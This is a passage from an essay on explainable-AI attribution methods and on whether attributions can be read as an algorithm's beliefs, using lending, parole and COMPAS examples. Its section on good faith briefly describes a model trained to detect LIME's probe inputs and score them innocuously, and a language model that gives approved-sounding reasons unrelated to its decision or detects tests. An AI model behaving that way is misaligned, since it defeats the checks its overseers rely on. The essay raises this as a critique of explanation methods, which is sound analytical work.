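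The averaging takes a lot of computation when a model has many inputs. Three inputs have only eight possible sets, but the 80 inputs of the reoffending network described earlier have about 10²⁴. So software usually samples some of the orders or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

Even exact values can seem wrong. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for some models, irrelevant inputs have non-zero Shapley values or relevant inputs have a value of zero. The paper counts an input as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that is enough to settle the prediction. Suppose our lender refuses anyone with a risk of 0.5 or more, which means anyone with both a low income and debt. An applicant with a higher income is certain to be accepted, so their debt is irrelevant. But its Shapley value for refusal, measured against the evenly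 split population, is 0.125, because debt makes refusal more likely when income is unknown. The paper concludes that such values should be expected to mislead decision makers. That seems right for anyone who reads them as proof of what settled the decision, though 0.125 is a sensible measure of debt's average contribution.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues kept gradients but fixed the problem of outputs that level off. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

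*attributionᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

In the lending example, income and debt rise together from 0 to 1, and each equals *α* at a given point on the line. The gradient for income is 0.2 + 0.4*α*, which averages 0.4. The gradient for debt is 0.4*α*, which averages 0.2. The calculation assumes that the model can score inputs with values between 0 and 1. Such values make sense for pixel brightness but less so for the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone has a debt.

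These numbers match the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with actual values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Along the straight line, the input that ends at 1 is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the output while the other is at zero. The researchers call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". An engineer looking for a bottleneck would probably want the straight-line answer.

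Integrated gradients also satisfy a set of axioms. Sensitivity requires that an input get some credit if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output. Plain gradients fail this test. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Completeness is the equivalent of efficiency. The method also gives zero credit to an input the function doesn't depend on, adds the attributions when models are added together, and treats interchangeable inputs alike.

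Many routes from the baseline to the input satisfy most of these conditions. A route that raises income fully before debt gives 0.2 and 0.4, matching one row of the Shapley table. The straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but an average over several routes, such as Shapley values, can also do so. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses further sets of conditions to single out integrated gradients.

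DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two other methods for neural networks, can fail to achieve implementation invariance. They pass credit backwards from the output one layer at a time, and their results can depend on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Two training runs could produce networks that give the same output for every applicant but lead to different explanations.

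Integrated gradients are practical for large networks. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation, even for images with thousands of pixels. But the method needs access to the gradients, whereas QII and LIME need only the model's outputs.

### What the numbers depend on

| Method | Low income | Existing debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input at a time, or gradients | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
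| QII, single inputs | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| QII, averaged over orders | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| LIME, widest to narrowest | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Shapley values, fixed baseline | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Every method gives low income more influence than debt and gives the missing loan history zero. Depending on the method, income counts for between one and a half times and twice as much as debt. A notice that used plus signs might therefore look the same under every method, even though the numbers behind it would mean different things.

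With real models, methods can disagree about the ranking of inputs as well. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Changing the baseline can have a larger effect than changing the method. Suppose the lender compares our applicant with someone who also has a low income but has no debt. The difference to explain is now 0.4, and Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign all of it to debt. Low income, which previously ranked first, now gets no credit. These methods give no credit to any input that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline image, the black parts of an object get none, even if the network relies on them.

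Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser, so that readers can treat the attributions as shares of the output. Lending has no obvious equivalent. An applicant with zero in every field may be impossible, and the lowest-risk applicant is an unrealistic comparison for most people. The average accepted applicant would at least be a useful baseline for someone who wants to know why others got the loan.

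### When two inputs always go together

So far, the missing loan history has had no influence under any method, but it can have some if it is correlated with an input the model does use. Suppose that in the lender's data, applicants with existing debt never have a loan history and applicants without debt always do, perhaps because all the debts are unpaid bills. *H* then always equals *D*. Income remains independent of both, and each problem affects half of the applicants.

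Shapley values need *v(S)*, the output when only some inputs are known, and the lending model can't run with gaps. So the software has to fill the gaps, and there are two common ways to do so. The marginal version, which some researchers call interventional, fills them with values from the whole population:

*v(S)* = E[*f(x_S, X_rest)*]

The conditional version, also known as observational, uses only people who match the applicant on the known inputs:

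*v(S)* = E[*f(X)* | *X_S* = *x_S*]

If the lender knows only that the applicant has no loan history, the marginal version gives her the population average of 0.3. The conditional version takes into account that everyone without a loan history has debts, so it gives 0.4.

| Inputs known | Marginal *v(S)* | Conditional *v(S)* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Low income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
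| No loan history | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Low income and debt | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Low income and no loan history | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Debt and no loan history | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Averaging over the six possible orders gives these Shapley values:

| | Low income | Existing debt | No loan history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Both sets add up to 0.4, the gap between the applicant and the average. In the conditional version, debt and loan history carry the same information, so whichever comes first in an order gets their shared contribution, and their influences end up equal. The influence of low income also rises slightly, even though its relation to the other inputs hasn't changed, because either debt or loan history can now reveal the debt before income is added. This happens in two thirds of the orders, and income then adds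 0.3 instead of 0.2. The lender could therefore alter the influence of income by adding a redundant column to its records, without changing the model.

### The dispute over which version is right

In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. Because these are hard to calculate, they suggested approximating them by assuming that the inputs are independent, which produces marginal averages. The approximation differed from the definition whenever inputs were correlated.

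Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal version, which had been treated as an approximation, should replace the conditional version as the definition. They gave an even simpler example, a model that outputs *x₁* and ignores *x₂*, with data in which the two are always equal. When both are 1, the conditional version gives the ignored input 0.25, half of the total to be explained, and the marginal version gives it zero. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies to the value function *v*. Under the conditional version, *v* depends on *x₂*, since knowing *x₂* reveals *x₁*.

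Janzing and colleagues argue that an attribution should describe what happens inside a technical system when someone sets its inputs, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. Setting the loan-history field to "none" does not put anyone in debt, so the other fields should keep their usual distribution. They worried that other researchers would try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately, and would make it worse.

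The marginal version has its own drawback, because calculating it requires the software to score applicants with both a debt and a loan history, a combination that never occurs in the data. This does no harm here because our formula ignores *H*. But a neural network may produce strange outputs for combinations absent from its training data, and those outputs then become part of the explanation of an ordinary case.

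In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar and colleagues argued that Shapley values have mathematical properties people would not expect of an explanation, and that the game-theoretic problem these values solve does not match what people use them for. They advised against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

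Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither version is flawed, because they are suited to different questions. They compared the two versions on a model trained to predict defaults from LendingClub loan records. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value under each version, then set up to ten of them to the population average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the other.

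This is weaker evidence than it looks. The model was linear in the log odds of default, and for a linear model the marginal value of an input is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. The log odds fall by exactly that amount when the input is set to the average, so the marginal version was almost certain to do better. The test does show that the marginal version is good for finding the inputs that would change this model's score.

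The conditional version did better in a different test. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional version also gives credit to correlated genes the model left out. This suits a biologist choosing genes for a laboratory test, who doesn't care which of them one particular model used. But when the researchers switched to a type of model that spreads weight across correlated genes, the marginal version improved too, so its weaker result was partly due to the original model.

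Conditional values may also help an investigator looking for discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among 25,535 people from their age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not their body mass index. Body mass index still had some importance under the conditional values because it is correlated with the inputs the model used. If *H* in the lending example were a protected characteristic, a regulator could see from its conditional value of 0.067 that the model scores that group as riskier without using the characteristic. Its marginal value of zero would correctly show that the model doesn't use *H*, but could easily be mistaken for evidence that the group was treated the same. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary analysis of correlations can also find such links.

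For an individual refusal, the marginal version is better. An applicant who saw 0.067 beside "no loan history" might spend a year building a loan history without changing her score. Chen and colleagues also favor being true to the model for most explanations. But their reply addresses only part of the objection from Kumar and colleagues. Although a specialist can match the method to the question, a customer with a list of influences usually can't tell which question it answers.

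Other researchers have tried to avoid choosing between marginal and conditional values. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes reporting the model's own contribution separately from that of the correlations. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses real-world causal links between the features. In our example, if the lack of a loan history pushes people into debt, then taking away someone's history also puts them in debt, and the causal values equal the conditional ones. If debt instead prevents people from building a history, the missing history gets zero and the causal values equal the marginal ones. The lender's data can't show which is true, because *H* equals *D* in both cases.

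### Current practice and language models

These methods are still in use. The 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey treats SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients as central examples, and much of the newer work varies their components. Some newer versions of integrated gradients follow a path that adapts to the model, while others gradually sharpen a blurred image instead of brightening a black one. QII is still partly used within SHAP, because estimating Shapley values while treating inputs as independent amounts to the same calculation. Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions that researchers should report with their attributions.

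The conditional approach is still developing in credit scoring. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) estimates how much one block of a credit record, such as recent applications for credit, changes the odds of default given everything else in the record. The true change is unknown for real applicants, so the paper tests its estimates on simulated ones, whose records depend on correlated levels of financial stress, credit maturity and credit seeking. Overall, 8.7% of the simulated applicants default, but among the 69% that a simulated lender accepts, only 3.3% do. A real lender that knew only how its accepted customers had behaved would therefore measure influence relative to an unusually safe population.

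Grouping inputs into blocks also changes the result. In our example, the debt and the missing loan history each add no evidence once the lender knows about the other. Taken separately, both would get zero, even though debt more than doubles the applicant's risk. Putting them in the same block solves this, but the explanation then can't distinguish the input the model uses from the one it ignores.

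Shapley values are also used to explain models that handle more than tables of numbers. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) relies on the same three properties and uniqueness theorem as the original SHAP paper. Zhang (2025), in *Interpreting AI Systems Through Features, Data, and Model Components*, describes parallel methods that credit an output to individual training examples or parts of the model instead of to inputs.

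For a language model, the inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every possible next token a score. The formulas above explain a single number, so someone must choose which one. If a bank used a language model to assess written loan applications, it could explain the score for "refuse", or the difference between the scores for "refuse" and "accept". Explaining a longer answer requires either a separate list of influences for each token or a single score for the whole text. If the model writes out some reasoning before its answer, the developer must also decide whether to hold that text fixed when words in the application change. Holding it fixed leaves out any influence the application had through the reasoning.

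A missing word is also harder to define than a missing debt. A developer can delete the word, replace the numbers that represent it with zeros, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, or compare the sentence with a paraphrase. Deleting "not" from "I do not have large debts" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "debts" leaves a fragment. The correlation problem is severe for text, because words depend heavily on their neighbours and most random deletions produce sentences that nobody would write.

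More inputs require more computation. An application of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, so the developer can't compute exact Shapley values without grouping the tokens into a few sentences or paragraphs. Integrated gradients would need only a few hundred calculations, but a bank that rents its language model from another company may not have access to the gradients. It would then have to alter the text and observe the output, as LIME does. The list of influences could include only the units the bank chose to alter, whether words, sentences or paragraphs.

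## Restating an attribution as a belief

Few customers can do much with a Shapley value of 0.2. A sentence is easier to use, and the obvious choice is one about a belief, such as "the algorithm thinks people with debts are more likely to default." Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that influence lists already work at the same level as everyday talk of beliefs and desires, and they reprinted Sarah's plus and minus signs as an example. Zerilli (2022) went further and described what an algorithm's beliefs would be, and why they might be enough for judging its decisions.

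### Dennett's three stances

Both papers start from Dennett's account of three strategies, or stances, that people use to predict the behaviour of complicated things. In the physical stance, people use the laws of physics and the facts about what a thing is made of. This works for anything in principle, but it takes far too long for an animal or a computer. In the design stance, people ignore the materials and rely on what the parts are for. Small children can work a video recorder this way because they know what each button is meant to do. In the intentional stance, people ignore the design as well and predict that the thing will do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires.

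Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move from the flow of electrons, or from millions of lines of code, would take enormous effort. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position of the pieces. Someone using this strategy lists the legal moves, perhaps 20 or 30, ranks them from best to worst and expects one of the top four or so. Four moves picked at random from 30 would include the one the computer makes only 13% of the time, so the strategy is useful even though it rarely singles out one move. It also helps explain a move afterwards. If the explanation is that the computer moved its knight because no other move gave it a better chance of winning, anyone who knows chess can judge whether that was a good decision.

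An insurer's model is harder to predict in this way than a chess computer. A good chess player can find strong moves by studying the board, without knowing anything about the computer. But nobody can work out by thought alone how much 800 miles a month should add to Sarah's risk, so anyone predicting the model's output has to find out what it has learned. Zerilli sees many post hoc explanations, including LIME, as attempts to find this out.

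### Why a belief might be enough

Zerilli and colleagues objected to a double standard. In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Human officials don't meet that standard. A loan officer may form an impression from an applicant's clothes within seconds, then give financial reasons for the decision. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards. Even a judge who says how much weight each factor received can't describe the brain process that produced those weights.

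Zerilli and colleagues compared input-influence explanations with a judge's sentencing remarks. Courts accept the judge's reasons, so they thought an algorithm should be able to meet the same demand by disclosing its weights. They also thought extra technical detail could make an explanation worse. For example, if Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, a catalogue of her brain states would only obscure those reasons.

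The evidence that human officials' reasons may often hide what influenced them could equally well support closer checks on officials too. Zerilli and colleagues would partly agree, since they want the standard to depend on what is at stake rather than on who or what decides. They also accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

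Zerilli's later argument depends less on this comparison and rests on his two requirements for an explanation, brevity and predictive accuracy. On brevity, if a council bans tall buildings, it is more useful to hear that it wants to preserve local recreational facilities and believes the ban will protect them than to see scans of the councillors' brains. On predictive accuracy, an explanation of why someone acted needs to identify the factors that were really at work, and we should be able to predict the same decision from those factors if events were replayed. Prediction alone isn't enough, because a person could predict a model's scores perfectly by running a copy of it without knowing why it produced them.

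It is unclear how accurate the predictions must be. Zerilli asks for accuracy significantly better than chance, and no worse than people achieve with explanations from human decision-makers. If an insurer denies the cheapest tier to 70% of drivers, someone who always guesses "denied" will be right 70% of the time, so the first test must require more than beating a coin toss. The second may be impossible to apply, since Zerilli concedes that nobody may be able to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their motives.

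Zerilli calls an algorithm's beliefs analogues of human ones, so he uses the word neither literally nor as a figure of speech. In 2018, he and his colleagues expected the equivalents in a computer to be elements of a programming language rather than beliefs as such. Zerilli thinks justification doesn't depend on whether anything inside the model corresponds to the belief. He also allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs would do just as well if it were equally brief and predictive.

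### Fed-in and built-in beliefs

A chess computer needs beliefs about where the pieces are and about which moves are legal or good. Zerilli makes the same distinction for a scoring model. Its fed-in beliefs are its input values, for example, that Sarah is 35 and drives 800 miles a month. Its built-in beliefs are the generalisations it has learned, for example, that night driving indicates accidents. If the model is a neural network, these generalisations are only implicit in its parameters.

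The beliefs fed into a model are easy to list, and some may be false. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She notes that if staff mistype 1% of them, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error. If errors are independent, the figure for 130 entries is about 73%. A defendant who saw every value could correct the mistakes, but a notice listing the top five influences would leave out at least 125 values.

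Built-in beliefs are harder to discover. Zerilli imagines that the parole network with 80 inputs has learned three generalisations, which he admits are very crude:

- A prisoner is high risk if the offence is above category 8 on a ten-point scale and the prisoner is over 21, and otherwise low risk.
- A prisoner is high risk if the number of criminal episodes is above some limit *n*, and otherwise low risk.
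- A prisoner who has behaved well is low risk, and one who hasn't is high risk.

If these are all the network's built-in beliefs, we can easily predict that it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence is in category 7 as low risk, because all three rules agree. The offence is not serious enough for the first rule, and the prisoner is too young for it. Zerilli gives no value for *n*, but a single episode would be within any sensible limit. Good behaviour also points to low risk.

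Now suppose that *n* is 3 and the next prisoner is 40, has also behaved well and is serving a sentence for a category 7 offence, but has six earlier episodes on file.

| Generalisation | 18-year-old, first offence | 40-year-old, six earlier episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Offence seriousness and age | Low | Low |
| Number of episodes | Low | High |
| Behaviour | Low | Low |

A majority vote makes the older prisoner low risk, but a cautious reader might treat any "high" as decisive. Applying the rules in order doesn't help, because each one ends with "otherwise", so the first would settle every case. The answer depends on how much weight the network gives each belief. Suppose it gives the prisoner 4 points for his record, −2 for good behaviour and −1 for the offence, and treats any total above zero as high risk. His total is 1, so he is high risk. If his record counts for only 2 points, his total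 is −1 and he is low risk. The three beliefs are the same either way, so a list of them isn't enough to predict his result.

Zerilli sometimes writes of a network's "strong beliefs". Attaching a strength to each belief would solve the problem, but the result would closely resemble the original attribution.

Beliefs can be useful without predicting every case. In another of Zerilli's examples, a tool associates a prisoner's Hispanic heritage, and a sibling's conviction for union picketing, with high criminality. The prisoner could use that to challenge the score in court without knowing what score anyone else would get. But the challenge would fail if the explanation cited heritage when the tool had not used it.

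### Wolves, huskies and snow

Zerilli's clearest example of a belief is that snow indicates a wolf. It comes from an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations would help people notice that it was bad. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, whose inputs came from an early layer of Inception, an image network Google had already trained. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

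The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged whether each student had identified the snow or the background.

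| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Identified snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The changes are large, but the sample was small. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

Zerilli restates the explanation in the first person, starting with "I believe that snow in an image indicates a wolf". Since snow isn't a property of wolves, anyone can see that the classification was unjustified. The belief reading works well here because it is brief and identifies a fault that a person could miss by looking only at the eight correct answers.

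Ribeiro and colleagues had arranged the correlation that produced the error, and only the classifier's image features came from a deep network. Zerilli nevertheless describes the classifier as a deep learning model that had overfitted its training data, and Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, attributes the error to a coincidental correlation. Ribeiro and colleagues could be confident about the snow because they had chosen the training photographs and checked the classifier on 60 others. The LIME explanations by themselves showed only that certain patches mattered in certain photographs. With an ordinary opaque model, someone would have to guess the generalisation from the patches and then test it on new images.

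Saying that the classifier "believed" snow meant a wolf would be slightly wrong, because it responded to light backgrounds as well as snow. It would probably have labeled a husky on pale sand a wolf, while someone who knew only about the snow would have expected the label "husky".

### What a belief adds to a number

When the Shapley method assigns 0.2 to our loan applicant's debt, the number describes one person compared with one baseline. The sentence "the algorithm believes that debt indicates default" is about debt in general, so inferring it from the number requires several assumptions.

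Restating an attribution as a belief can wrongly suggest that the input always pushes the prediction in the same direction. Sarah's two pluses are for doing 20% of her driving at night, so they are not evidence about a driver who does 60%. That driver's predicted risk might be lower if most such drivers in the data were careful professionals.

The sentence also leaves out interactions. For the lending model, the accurate belief would be that debt indicates default among people with low incomes, but the single figure of 0.2 doesn't include that condition.

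Restating an attribution as a belief also omits the baseline. Our applicant's low income ranked first against one baseline and got no credit against another. A writer who restated both results as beliefs would report, about the same refusal, that the algorithm considers low income the main sign of default and that it attaches no importance to low income.

Finally, the writer needs a human concept that matches what the model responds to. The word "snow" was close but not exact. Rudin describes a worse case, in which the saliency maps for one photograph looked essentially the same whether the label was "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". A map like that shows which part of the image affects the network's output but not how the network uses it, so any belief about fur or ears would come from the reader. Even with insurance data, where every input has a name, the hidden layers of a neural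 network combine the inputs into new quantities that there may be no word for.

A careful writer can avoid most of these problems without using the word "believes". For example, "Among applicants on low incomes, the model assigns a higher risk to those with debts" is short, true of the lending model and useful for predicting other cases.

### Whether a few beliefs can predict COMPAS

Zerilli argues that a belief system need not be rich to be predictive, and cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. According to him, they found that COMPAS, a risk tool with 137 variables, was predictable from only a person's age and number of previous convictions.

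The study appears to have compared people's predictions and COMPAS's predictions with what defendants went on to do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. To predict COMPAS itself, the participants would have had to predict its scores, which, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, run from 1 to 10.

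Two predictors can be about equally accurate and still disagree often. A participant who was right about 62% of defendants could have agreed with COMPAS on anywhere from 27% to 97% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to establish that a prisoner who knew a few beliefs about age and convictions could predict a COMPAS score.

They fit better with an argument by Rudin, who reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. If so, a court could use the three rules instead, and nobody would have to work out what the more complicated tool believes.

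### Explanations that are partly wrong

Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations is more general. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, so she concludes that all post hoc explanations must be wrong for some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

An explanation can also predict the right score from the wrong factor. Rudin imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data, so an explanation could predict the model's scores fairly well from race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own linear model, which included race, assumed that COMPAS used the same factors, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Conditional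 Shapley values carry a similar risk. They gave 0.067 to the missing loan history, which our lending model does not use.

Zerilli accepts that citing race would be somewhat misleading. But he thinks the explanation would still be valuable if it predicted the scores, because it would reflect a real connection between race, age and criminal history. He denies that simplification is what makes explanations misleading.

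To defend this last point in more detail, Fleisher breaks the objection into three premises: explanation models don't compute the same function as the original model, they don't match its outputs perfectly, and an explanation with both failings probably doesn't provide much understanding. He accepts the first two but rejects the third, because scientific models have the same failings and people learn a great deal from them.

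Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. This isn't true of any real gas, and the van der Waals equation is more accurate because it allows for interactions, but the simpler law still captures a regularity. Biologists' models of why vampire bats share food are even less realistic, because they assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Fleisher calls such deliberate inaccuracies idealisations. They simplify a model, show which details make no difference and direct attention to one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME's linear models do the same for a neural network.

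The lending model illustrates both sides' views. With its widest neighbourhood, LIME assigned 0.4 to low income and 0.2 to debt, from a baseline of zero.

| Applicant | Actual risk | Risk according to the linear explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income, no debt | 0.1 | 0 |
| Higher income, debt | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Low income, no debt | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Low income, debt | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The explanation gets every risk wrong by 0.1 and wrongly counts debt against applicants with higher incomes. But if the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 0.5 or more, the explanation predicts all four decisions correctly, which is a good result for an idealisation. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 0.35, the explanation wrongly predicts that an applicant with a low income and no debt will be refused, and she can't tell from the two numbers that this prediction is wrong.

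Scientists know fairly well when the ideal gas law works. A developer who uses LIME can get similar information by testing the linear model on nearby cases, where Fleisher agrees the model must be highly faithful. A customer normally gets only the list. So Fleisher's argument shows that an inaccurate explanation can provide understanding, but it defends the developer's use of LIME better than it defends the notice sent to the customer.

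Fleisher also sets a limit on explanations that counts against Zerilli's view of the race example. He thinks someone refused a loan is owed the moral reasons for the decision, and those reasons must be true. If the lender cites low income, low income must have led to the refusal. On this view, an explanation may simplify how the factors combined, but it can't replace one factor with another just because the two are correlated.

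Rudin would rather avoid the problem by using interpretable models. She says their accuracy often doesn't differ significantly from that of more complex models when the data is a table of meaningful features. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and correcting the data using interpretable models improved results much more. Fleisher agrees that developers should prefer interpretable models where they are comparably accurate, but notes that many developers see a significant advantage in neural networks for tasks such as image recognition and translation. Zerilli writes mostly about areas such as parole and insurance, where the records are tables of meaningful features, so his case for accepting a brief explanation of an opaque model may be weakest there.

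### When a belief is not enough

People can inspect and redesign software much more easily than a brain, so they have reason to demand more from software. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led the aircraft's flight-control software to push the nose down. One could say that the software believed the nose was too high and acted accordingly. But the investigators needed to know why the designers had let the software rely on one sensor, and they could not have learned that from a list of its beliefs.

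Zerilli accepts that malfunctions may require an explanation of the design. He makes another exception for beliefs that nobody knows how to assess. For example, a medical model might learn that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. This is probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively, but a doctor who knew only the model's belief might wrongly conclude that asthma protects people.

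These exceptions narrow the disagreement about double standards. Sarah may not want a technical account of the insurer's model, but a regulator might, and the insurer can give it to the regulator without sending it to her. The objection that too much detail confuses people applies to Sarah's notice, not to the regulator's inspection. But Zerilli treats the need for deeper explanations as exceptional, while someone who stresses how easily people can change software would expect them wherever the stakes are high and the cost is reasonable.

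### Contradictory beliefs and trivial goals

The intentional stance assumes a rational agent, which is not supposed to hold contradictory beliefs. But restating local explanations as beliefs can easily produce contradictions. For example, the lender's model might appear to believe that debt matters when it refuses one customer and that debt is irrelevant when it accepts another. Zerilli acknowledges in a footnote that beliefs taken from single decisions may not hold more widely and may contradict the system's other beliefs.

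Here, adding "for people on low incomes" removes the contradiction. But a model with ten other yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 combinations, and the effect of debt could differ in each. Each condition added to make the belief more accurate lengthens the explanation. Zerilli admits a similar difficulty when many inputs contribute equally, because a short list of them won't predict reliably and a complete one may be too long to understand. His two requirements therefore conflict most for models with many interactions between inputs, which are also the hardest for people to understand without an explanation.

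Desires raise the opposite problem, because there is little to say about them. We can say that a chess computer wants to win, or that a thermostat wants to keep a room at 22 degrees. But a parole tool assigns risk scores as it learned to from its training data, and saying that it wants to do so adds little. Zerilli replies that the goal still matters. Knowing that someone thinks a long record indicates reoffending doesn't tell us what they will do unless we also know that they sit on a parole board and are trying to assess risk accurately. He concedes that the desires of such tools are trivial compared with their beliefs.

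The concession matters more than he suggests. Most of the predictive power in the chess example comes from the goal, because anyone who knows the rules can use it to rank the moves. The parole tool has no informative goal, so nearly all of the predictive power has to come from its generalisations, which would predict equally well if nobody called them beliefs.

Stating the goal exactly can still be useful. Rudin describes the usual aim of these tools as predicting whether someone will be arrested again, which is not the same as predicting whether they will commit another crime. Zerilli and colleagues point out that arrest data can reflect discriminatory policing. A prisoner from a heavily policed area might have good grounds to object to a tool that aims to predict arrests, even if all its beliefs about arrests are correct.

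### The assumption of good faith

Beliefs predict a person's actions only if the person isn't hiding other motives. Zerilli imagines a parole officer with an undisclosed connection to a prisoner. The officer's decisions will make no sense until someone exposes the connection. He thinks this problem doesn't arise for supervised learning systems, which learn from labelled examples, because they aren't sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives.

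This is reasonable for a model like the insurer's, which turns inputs into a score and has no separate aim to conceal. But the insurer may have an aim to conceal. It could choose the baseline or attribution method that makes its decisions look most acceptable. It could even train a model to recognise the artificial cases that LIME generates and score them innocuously, while treating real customers differently. The explanation would then accurately describe how the model behaves on the artificial cases but not how it treats Sarah.

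Zerilli's argument was about systems that make narrow predictions, and it doesn't apply to language models that explain their own decisions. Such an explanation is another output of the model. If developers have trained the model to produce answers that people approve of, it may have learned to give acceptable reasons whether or not those reasons influenced the decision. An attribution calculated from outside doesn't depend on the model's own account, but it assumes that the model processes altered inputs in the same way as real ones, which may be false if the model can detect tests.

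## Testing whether the attribution predicts the model's decisions

Zerilli wants an explanation to predict the model's behaviour, and researchers can test whether an attribution does. The attribution might not depend on the model at all, in which case it could predict decisions only by luck. It might conflict with the result of another method, so that a customer's beliefs about the algorithm would depend on which software the company had bought. Or it might depend on the model and agree with the other methods, but still not help anyone predict what the model will do with a different input.

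### Whether the attribution depends on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested explanations of image classifiers by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers and producing the saliency map again. In one version of the test, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked back. In another, they randomised only one layer. A network with random parameters has lost what it learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned.

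The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks matched more than 95% of those labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces nearly the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map doesn't describe any connection between images and labels. The researchers compare this to an explanation of a CT scan that stays the same after someone has assigned the diagnoses at random.

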